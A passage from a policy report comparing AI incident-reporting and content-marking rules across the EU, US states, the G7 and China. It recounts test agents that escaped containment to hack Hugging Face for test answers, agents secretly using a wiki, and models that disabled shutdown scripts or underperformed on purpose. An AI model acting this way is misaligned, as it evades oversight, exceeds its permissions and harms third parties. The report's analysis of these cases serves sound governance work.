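The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the provider's response. A root cause analysis can follow. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company's lawyers one less reason to advise against reporting.

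California requires much less. According to the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The 24-hour warning goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police, and members of the public can also report incidents to the state.

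New York has the shortest general deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

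Suppose a company's AI agent helps to run a city's power grid:

| Event | Term | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that the agent would cut the power if a sensor failed | Hazard | No incident report, but the provider considers the result in its risk assessment | No report |
| The agent sends the command, and an engineer blocks it in time | Near miss | No separate report | No report, unless the agent deceived its developer |
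| The power fails and a hospital patient dies | Incident | 2 days if the disruption is serious and irreversible, otherwise 10 days for the death | 15 days, if loss of control over the model caused the death |

The EU Code covers near misses only in reports of serious incidents, which must include any connected patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on earlier near misses. Without a serious incident, the authorities may never see that data. Action 2 of the Hiroshima Code is wider, since it covers vulnerabilities, emerging risks and misuse as well as incidents, but developers decide what to pass on.

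The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, is also based on harm. It does not list cybersecurity breaches separately, although the EU Code gives them their own deadline. A provider could therefore argue that a break-in with no further consequences is not a serious incident. The EU Code supports that argument to some extent, because it gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. But a five-day deadline for cyberattacks would have little purpose if most cyberattacks did not count as serious incidents.

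California's definition has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

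Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and did nothing with them, the developer would have to report the theft within five days under the EU Code, but would not have to report it in California. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that New York and Illinois use the same definition as California. They object that a developer must determine whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event shows a greater risk, before it knows if it must report, even though one purpose of reporting is to find this out. They would make reporting mandatory for theft of weights and loss of control even without harm.

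The usual objection to a wider definition is that authorities would get more reports than they could read. Arnold and Llerena propose limiting the burden by keeping most reports short and giving less urgent events longer deadlines. In the worst cases, a company could send a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the emergency.

Another OpenAI case from 2026 shows how harm-based deadlines can fail. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents took over a dormant website for two months and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts. They stole nothing and did no measurable damage. OpenAI did send the Commission an incident report, but without a recognised harm, none of the four EU deadlines clearly applied. The Commission would not reveal when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it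 came "without undue delay". Outside researchers had discovered the agents' activity, which points to another weakness, that a deadline starting when the provider becomes aware of an incident has no effect if the provider fails to notice it.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It has 29 criteria for describing an event, including its date, its severity, the type of harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Only some criteria are mandatory. The framework is a template for governments and other bodies that collect reports, and it creates no duty to report and no deadline. It is separate from the Hiroshima questionnaire, which the OECD also runs.

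The European Commission has come closest to using the OECD framework. Its draft guidance on incidents with high-risk AI systems, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to align with the framework "wherever possible". But this guidance concerns Article 73 of the Act, and the duty of model providers comes from Article 55, which the draft expressly does not address. Models with systemic risk have a separate template, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes alongside the EU Code's list of required information. California's four-item form does not follow the OECD's criteria either.

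The framework could still make reports easier to compare. If each authority recorded the type of harm in the same way, analysts could count similar events across countries even where legal duties differed. But they could not correct for events that only some countries' laws cover.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) says that the models, without being told to, left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

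The introduction to OpenAI's later technical report and the two companies' public statements give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The agents begin to reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | They compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
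| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself, and reported it to law enforcement. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

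The next table shows what each framework would have required of OpenAI. The dates assume that the relevant deadline began on 20 July.

| Framework | Was a report due? | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | No fixed duty, but OpenAI should share information as appropriate | None |
| Seoul commitments | No | None |
| EU Code | Disputed | 25 July |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to a state official | 4 August, if the event had qualified |
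| New York's RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in effect | 23 July, if it had been in effect and the event had qualified |

**Hiroshima Code.** Action 2 covers incidents after deployment, so it does not apply to a test of an unreleased prototype. Action 4 does apply, because it includes "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" at any stage of a system's life. OpenAI's public statement and technical report contain far more detail than the G7 asks for. A private briefing to a few other developers might also have been enough.

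The main argument against a duty to report under EU law is that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy, that the case therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems (MLex, 2026). OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but the agents' actions affected a real company.

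The other argument for a duty to report is that one of the two models was a commercial product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is available in Europe, so its provider must report serious incidents. OpenAI was testing a version with fewer safeguards, but the EU Code treats versions with different safeguards as the same model. The Code also covers incidents in which a model was only indirectly involved, which would matter here because the prototype carried out most of the intrusion. However, GPT-5.6 launched broadly in July, so the duty may depend on whether the model was already on the EU market during the intrusion.

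The case for a duty to report looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the prototype. The prototype was the more capable model, but if it alone had escaped, the incident would have been easier to place under the research exemption.

OpenAI told the Commission about the intrusion before going public, and Anthropic did the same with a similar case, according to an EU official quoted in a Reuters report on Euronext's site. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv article that describes OpenAI's message as a notification under the AI Act.

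**California.** The intrusion injured nobody, so only the fourth category, on deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena take its elements one at a time:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not publicly known in July whether they had tried to hide this.
- **Not a test for that behaviour.** The test measured hacking skills in a closed environment, and OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. This element is arguably met.
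- **A materially greater risk of catastrophe.** This is the hardest to show, because the damage was limited and most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the risk somewhat.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

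In California, large frontier developers must also periodically send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These confidential summaries might have provided some warning, but they concern risks in general, so they would not necessarily mention a particular event.

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard because the agents compromised another company's infrastructure. The monitor's text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, and the label has no legal effect. But the same event can be an incident in an international database and still fall below the reporting threshold of the state where the developer is headquartered.

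### What the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new power to demand information in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Euractiv, it did not name the companies. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in early October about the cyberattacks by their agents.

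The clearest account of the questions dates from November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an article by the news outlet Rapporteur, in which a Commission spokesperson said that the questions focused on:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response

The Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The November article calls this a request for additional information, which suggests a second round of requests. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October and mentions no others, so the two articles may describe the same ones.

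These questions cover more than an incident report would. The first could reveal events the companies did not consider reportable, and the third concerns what they did afterwards. The Commission can also ask these questions without first deciding whether Article 55 applied to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January and lead to fines. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not need to settle whether OpenAI reported in time, but the research exemption could still apply. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers doubted whether the Act extended this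 far.

An open letter from three civil society groups, which Uuk also summarises, urges EU leaders to ensure that the EU can verify what providers say, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The wiki case supports this demand, since outside researchers found the agents there.

### Sharing between companies

A report to an authority does not automatically reach other developers. California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention competitors. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. So if OpenAI discovers a new way for agents to escape from a test, Google learns of it only if OpenAI publishes it or tells Google directly.

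Action 4 of the Hiroshima Code is the most explicit call for this kind of sharing. The G7 wants developers to exchange evaluation reports and information on security risks and dangerous capabilities, and to set up or join bodies that develop shared tools and practices. The EU Code covers the subject only in a recital, an introductory passage that explains the commitments. In it, the signatories recognise that sharing evaluation methods has advantages and that cooperation may involve agreements to exchange information.

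The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is voluntary, and developers outside the Forum have no right to the information. The exchanges are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly members warn one another or whether they share their most embarrassing failures.

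One objection to closer cooperation is that competitors who exchange commercially sensitive information can break the rules against cartels in both the EU and the United States. The risk depends on what they share. A warning that agents can escape through a flaw in common software reveals little about prices or strategy. Release dates and development plans are more sensitive, and an agreement between competitors to delay their next models would be riskier still. Competition law therefore gives companies little reason to withhold a technical warning, but more reason to take legal advice before making joint decisions about releases.

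Confidentiality can be a better reason to wait. A description of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, and details of a break-in may expose the victim's systems. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about the flaw so the maker could repair it, and began notifying the owners of other services that its agents had used. A company can share information in stages, first with those who can fix the problem, then with other developers, and later with the public. The G7's condition that reporting should protect intellectual property rarely prevents this, since a useful warning need not include model weights or source code.

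The incidents of 2026 have increased the pressure for a common arrangement. In September OpenAI said that the industry should agree on standards for reporting misaligned behaviour, and it promised its own disclosure framework. The day before, three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on leading AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact to exchange warnings could build on the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. If it also committed the companies to slow down together, they would first need to resolve the competition question.

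## How do the rules on marking AI-generated content compare?

The EU and China require companies to mark AI-generated content. The G7 also calls for marking in action 7 of the Hiroshima Code, but only where technically feasible. The EU's requirement is in Article 50 of the AI Act, not in the EU Code, so anyone who compares only the two codes could miss it. In June 2026 the EU added a separate code on how to comply with Article 50. China's rules took effect in September 2025 and also apply to online platforms and the people who post.

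### How the techniques work and how they fail

| Technique | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The AI service records in the file that AI made the content, and adds a digital signature that reveals later changes | A screenshot leaves the metadata behind, and plain text has no place for it |
| Watermark | The service makes small changes to pixels, sound or word choice that people don't notice but a detector can find | Heavy editing, paraphrasing or a deliberate attack can destroy it, and a forger may copy it onto genuine content |
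| Fingerprinting | The provider stores a short description of each output and compares other files with it later | It recognises only outputs that the provider has stored, and storage raises costs and privacy problems |
| Visible label | A word, icon or spoken notice tells people directly | Anyone can crop it out or add it to a real photo |

The EU's separate *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026; the marking code) concludes that no single technique is good enough for most content. It also mentions forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, but its drafters considered it too immature to rely on. A missing mark therefore proves little, since the content may come from an AI tool that adds none.

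Length matters a great deal for watermarks in text. In one common method, a secret key splits the model's vocabulary into two halves, in a new way for each token, and the model slightly favours one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens. Ordinary text contains about 50% of them. Suppose a watermarked text contains 65%:

- **20 tokens:** 13 are favoured tokens. Ordinary text reaches this number by chance about 13% of the time.
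- **200 tokens:** 130 are favoured tokens. Ordinary text does this less than once in 50,000 cases.

The marking code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, from watermarking.

### What the G7 wants under action 7

The marks the G7 calls for in action 7 should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. Developers should try to provide tools that let people check whether content came from the developer's system. The G7 also encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

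The phrase "where technically feasible" lets each company decide what is feasible. A developer whose text watermark works well on long essays but badly on short emails could claim to follow the Hiroshima Code whether it marked only the essays or decided that watermarking text is not feasible yet.

Article 50 also contains the words "technically feasible", but with a narrower effect. Providers must mark their output regardless, and feasibility limits only how effective, interoperable, robust and reliable the marking must be.

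The provenance part of version 1 of the OECD questionnaire allowed a company to describe its watermark without revealing how often the detector missed it. A company could also answer that it used no watermark.

### Why the EU Code has no rule on marking

The EU Code is about models, while marking concerns the output of AI systems. Article 50 regulates that output through two main duties:

- **Providers** of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated (Article 50(2)).
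- **Deployers** must disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest (Article 50(4)).

A table matching the Hiroshima Code to the EU Code would show no EU equivalent for action 7, on marking AI-generated content, although EU law is stricter than the G7 on this point. A company that relied on that table could sign the EU Code, leave its AI-generated images unmarked and break the law. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for unmarked output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for model providers.

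Article 50 also applies to many more companies than the EU Code does. A small firm that sells an image app built on another company's model is the provider of a generative system, so it must make sure the app's output carries marks. It may rely on marks that the model's developer adds, but it remains responsible for them.

### What the marking code requires of providers

The European Commission published its voluntary marking code on 10 June 2026, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, signatories use both signed metadata and a watermark. If a screenshot removes the metadata, the watermark should remain. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, needs only a watermark. Fingerprinting is optional and not enough on its own.

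The EU's AI transparency code has a provision on richer provenance data but does not name a standard. In *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), IPTC, a standards body for the news media, interprets the provision as a reference to C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata.

Signatories must also provide a free detection tool, which must be open to the public if the public may see the content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee, but never journalists, researchers or authorities. They may restrict detectors for watermarks in plain text to verified experts, because these detectors are less reliable and a false result could mislead people. A teacher who suspects that a pupil used a chatbot may therefore be unable to check with such a detector.

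A detector generally recognises only its own provider's watermark, so someone checking a suspicious picture would have to try one tool after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They could do so through a shared detection service or a readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

Marks should survive ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, and printing and scanning. But the code sets no maximum error rate, and providers test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two signatories could therefore both report good results with detectors of very different quality.

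### What it requires of deployers

Signatories that publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label them no later than when someone first sees or hears them. They can use a free EU icon with the letters "AI" or an equivalent label. A video needs the label at the start and after interruptions such as advertising breaks. An audio-only deepfake needs a spoken notice at the start.

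Article 50 makes two important exceptions:

- **Edited text.** A text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can thus publish an AI-drafted article without a label once an editor has checked it. Signatories outside the media must describe their review process but do not have to record each review, so outsiders may find it hard to tell a careful edit from a quick glance.
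- **Artistic work.** Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still need disclosure, but in a form that does not spoil the work. An exhibition could put the notice in its leaflet.

The Commission interprets the artistic exception strictly in its final guidelines on Article 50, published on 20 July 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the lighter rules do not cover purely commercial or informative content. In films, AI-generated backgrounds probably need no label, but AI-generated actors and digital de-aging do. The guidelines also exempt some output, including translations, source code and short outputs, from machine-readable marking.

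The Commission found the marking code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which brings together the EU's member states, did the same the next day. Signatories can now use the code as a recognised way to show compliance, and authorities may take it into account when they set a fine. However, following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and it does not create a presumption of conformity, the stronger legal effect that harmonised EU standards have.

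### What has applied since August 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of existing systems four more months to add machine-readable marks, but it did not postpone the requirement to label deepfakes.

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must label deepfakes and certain published texts; providers must mark the output of systems new to the market |
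| 2 December 2026 | Providers must also mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August |

For four months, a company that published a deepfake made with an older image generator had to label it, while the generator's provider did not yet have to mark the generator's output. Images, audio and video generated before 2 August 2026 do not need a label. For text, the rule depends on the date of publication rather than the date of generation, so an unreviewed article that an AI wrote in July needed a label if it was published in September.

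### What companies have committed to

The European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) lists 266 signatories as of 18 November. The provider section has 103 signatories and the deployer section has 219, with 56 signing both. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were among the first to file Hiroshima reports, all signed the provider section. The marking code is more specific than action 7 of the Hiroshima Code, since it calls for two layers of marking on most content and a free detector. Amazon and xAI are not on the list and have to show by other means that they comply with Article 50.

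The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI content carries marks. A single large image generator may produce more content than dozens of small signatories combined, and companies that only sell marking tools can also sign the provider section.

Marking practices will probably change most for text, because it is the hardest content to mark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text from its model Claude, and that experts reject claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

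### China's labelling measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. A mandatory national standard on labelling methods took effect the same day, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

The measures require two kinds of label. AI services must put an implicit label in a file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The regulator encourages watermarks but does not require them. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* explains that services must also add an explicit label, which people can see or hear, where the public might otherwise be confused. A user can request a version without the explicit label. The service must then tell the user that they are responsible for labelling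 the content, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

Platforms have to check the metadata of what people post and add a notice:

| What the platform finds | What its notice tells viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

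Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

The regulator chose this design partly because of cost. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports an official's explanation that metadata suits most platforms' technical abilities and budgets better than complex watermarks do. For the same reason, platforms do not have to run detectors for AI content. The official also says the major platforms complied quickly, but the official's bureau has an interest in presenting the rules as a success.

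| | Hiroshima Code | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Article 50 is binding; the marking code is voluntary | Binding |
| Hidden mark | Where feasible | Metadata and a watermark for most content, under the marking code | Metadata; a watermark is optional |
| Visible label | Encouraged | Deepfakes and some published text | Content that might confuse the public |
| Platforms | No specific action | No duty to label if they only host content | Must check metadata and add notices |
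| People who post | No specific action | Professional users must label | All users must declare |

A watermark under the EU's marking code is harder to lose than China's metadata. But a viewer in the EU may have to upload the content to a detector to find the watermark, while Chinese platforms show a notice to every viewer. The EU's visible label depends mainly on the honesty of whoever publishes the content.

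### An example: one picture in Japan, France and China

On 3 December 2026, a hotel chain uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of one of its hotels, with a pool twice as large as the real one. The generator has been on the EU market since 2025. The chain posts the picture as an advertisement for customers in Japan, France and China.

| | Japan, under the Hiroshima Code | France | China |
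|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | Should mark the picture where feasible | Must mark it, because the extra time ended on 2 December | Must add an implicit label and probably a visible one, if it operates as a service in China |
| Hotel chain | No duty under the Code | Must label the picture as a deepfake | Must declare it when posting |
| Platform | No duty under the Code | No duty to label | Must check the metadata and add a notice |

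The picture is a deepfake under EU law because it makes a real product look better than it is. According to Reed Smith, the Commission gives almost the same example in its guidelines. If the chain had shown the hotel accurately and generated only the sky behind it, the picture would not need a visible label in France.

Labelling only the French version may not be enough. The Commission considers that a deepfake on the open internet can fall under Article 50 if people in the EU use it, even if the publisher did not target them. The chain would have to label the Japanese version too or block EU visitors from it.

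These rules do not conflict, because one file can carry a watermark, both kinds of metadata and a visible label. The chain's simplest option is to put the EU icon on every version and also declare the picture as AI-generated on the Chinese platform. If the picture comes from a foreign generator that does not add China's implicit label, the platform may tell viewers only that it "may be" AI-generated, even though the chain has declared that it is.

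Suppose a tourist takes a screenshot, crops out the icon and posts it again. The screenshot doesn't carry over the metadata, so a Chinese platform adds a notice only if the tourist declares that the picture is AI-generated or the platform detects other traces of AI. In France, a tourist who posts in a private capacity is not a deployer and has no duty to label the picture. If the generator's provider follows the marking code, the watermark should survive, and anyone who knows which generator made the picture can check it with the provider's free tool.

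## How does China's framework compare with the G7 and EU codes?

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers the main catastrophic dangers listed in the Hiroshima Code and the EU Code, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Unlike either code, it also treats threats to ideological security and foreign export controls as safety risks. The framework is voluntary, but China has separate binding rules for generative AI services. Companies based in China cannot file a Hiroshima report, but they must obey the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU.

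### Three versions in three years

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the standards committee TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also wrote the labelling measures. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

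| Version | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Two classes of risk: flaws in the technology and dangers in its use |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | A third class for wider effects on society; five risk levels; more on open-source models, weapons and loss of control |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | More on AI agents, robots and automated cyberattacks, with an appendix on managing the risks of agents |

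### How the framework classifies risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks and then proposes technical countermeasures for each group of them. These examples show the range:

| Group | Example of a risk | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | Bias enters a model during design or training | Secure development standards that remove as many discriminatory tendencies as possible |
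| Data | Attackers poison the training data | Accurate, diverse data from legitimate sources, with filtering |
| AI systems | Export restrictions cut off chips or software | Attention to supply chain security |
| Real-world use | Non-experts get help with making weapons | Limits on what a service can do, and better tracing of its end use |
| Cognitive effects | Fake news and social media bots serve "cognitive warfare" | Research into detecting AI-generated content |

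Most of these countermeasures are goals without a test or threshold. For example, a developer should trace the end use of its system, but the framework doesn't specify how closely it must check its customers. The Hiroshima Code is similarly general, but the EU Code requires a provider to define measurable risk tiers and justify a release against them.

Version 2.0 introduced five risk grades, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, the grade depends on where and how widely people use the AI, and on how intelligent it is. The same model could therefore have a low grade in a translation app and a high one in the control room of a power grid. The EU's systemic risk category instead applies to the model itself, whatever product it ends up in.

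Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn its grading system into a formal standard. Without a standard, two regulators could grade the same product differently.

### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Version 1.0 already mentioned AI that copies itself, acquires outside resources and tries to seize control from humans. It did so in one sentence, under ethical risks, and described this as a future danger.

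Sheehan and Singer found a much deeper discussion in version 2.0. TC260 added an appendix on trustworthy AI, whose first item is that humans should make the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control", which would let an operator stop a system at once. It also warned that terrorists could learn about weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

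One countermeasure for weapons risks is to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of the training set. This measure, which was also in version 1.0, does not fully address the new warning. A model that was not trained on a dangerous document may still find it online and explain it to a user, so a developer would also have to filter what the model retrieves and its answers.

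TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen. Citing industry reports, it describes models that:

- disabled a shutdown script so that they could continue a task
- performed worse on purpose after recognising a test
- broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores

The third case closely resembles the intrusion at Hugging Face, though the text names no company. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may attack a computer system without being told to. The framework's treatment of deception and deliberate underperformance is closer to the EU Code than to the Hiroshima Code, which mentions neither.

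Outside the standards committee, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, the warning may reflect only the journal's own view, and the *Qiushi* article does not call for slower AI development.

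### What is voluntary and what is binding

The framework has no legal force, but regulators may still use it. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts an interview in which Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 a benchmark that they may use when supervising AI products.

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion of the state.

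SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets basic safety requirements for these services. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but companies still have a strong reason to follow it because it helps them prepare for the security assessment. Such requirements can be concrete. For example, under a TC260 document from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions it is not supposed to answer.

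TC260's voluntary text can also lead quickly to firmer rules. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labelling standards have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with the NIST framework. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report for a Brussels think tank, describes private AI firms in China as effectively subordinate to the state's aims. Ignoring a voluntary framework is therefore probably riskier for a Chinese company than for an American one.

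### The framework beside the two codes

| | China's framework | Hiroshima Code | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Technical flaws, misuse and effects on society, from false answers to lost jobs | Seven groups of risk, to consider "as appropriate" | Four specified systemic risks, plus others that the provider identifies |
| Who is responsible | Developers, service providers and users, with state supervision | Developers | Model providers, with most duties for models with systemic risk |
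| Disclosure | General advice to disclose capabilities and risks | Public transparency reports, and sharing with other organisations | Mostly confidential documents for the AI Office |
| Content control and national security | Both are among the framework's aims | Concern about disinformation and threats to democratic values | No political content rules; national security law can justify redactions |

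**Responsibility.** Unlike the G7 and EU codes, China's framework includes guidance for people who only use AI, though companies still carry the main responsibility. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the Chinese state broadcaster's site, says companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, while the government improves rules, standards and monitoring. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, describes a combination of self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This would go further than the Hiroshima process, in which the OECD does not check the substance of reports. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, acknowledges that China still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

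**Disclosure.** In version 1.0, TC260 recommends that companies "properly disclose" how their AI works, what it can do and what risks it poses. It sets no format or deadline, and China has no public collection of company reports like the OECD's. Companies give the state more detailed information through security assessments and algorithm registration. Similarly, the EU's AI Office sees much more than the public does.

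**Content and national security.** Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The framework has a wider purpose but still covers content. Version 1.0 lists threats to "ideological security" among the risks of AI-generated content, and version 3.0 lists illegal output as a possible result of bad training data or attacks on a model. Both versions also count foreign export controls on chips and software as a supply chain risk. A developer cannot reduce that risk by making its model behave better, so a safety evaluation under the EU Code would not cover it.

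### "Safety" in Beijing and Brussels

The official statement on version 2.0 describes the goal as a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The G7 uses almost the same language, calling for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and in official use it includes the security of the state and its ideology.

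A public chatbot in China that accurately described the 1989 crackdown on protesters in Tiananmen Square would risk breaking the content rules, so its developer would count the answer as a safety failure and add a filter. The EU Code does not treat such an answer as a systemic risk, so the filter would be irrelevant to the provider's duties under it. A high score on a Chinese safety test could therefore mean that a model reliably avoids forbidden political topics, refuses to help with weapons, or both. A reader in Europe would need separate results for each.

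This example also comes close to a conflict. The G7 says organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that undermine democratic values, and a filter on accurate political history arguably does that. A company could use the filter only in China, but it would then have to run separate products, and the Chinese one would still be hard to reconcile with the Hiroshima Code.

The EU Code and China's framework agree more closely on what "control" means. In both, losing control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI. Sheehan and Singer add that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control, which gives Chinese leaders their own reason to take the danger seriously.

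### What Chinese companies have promised

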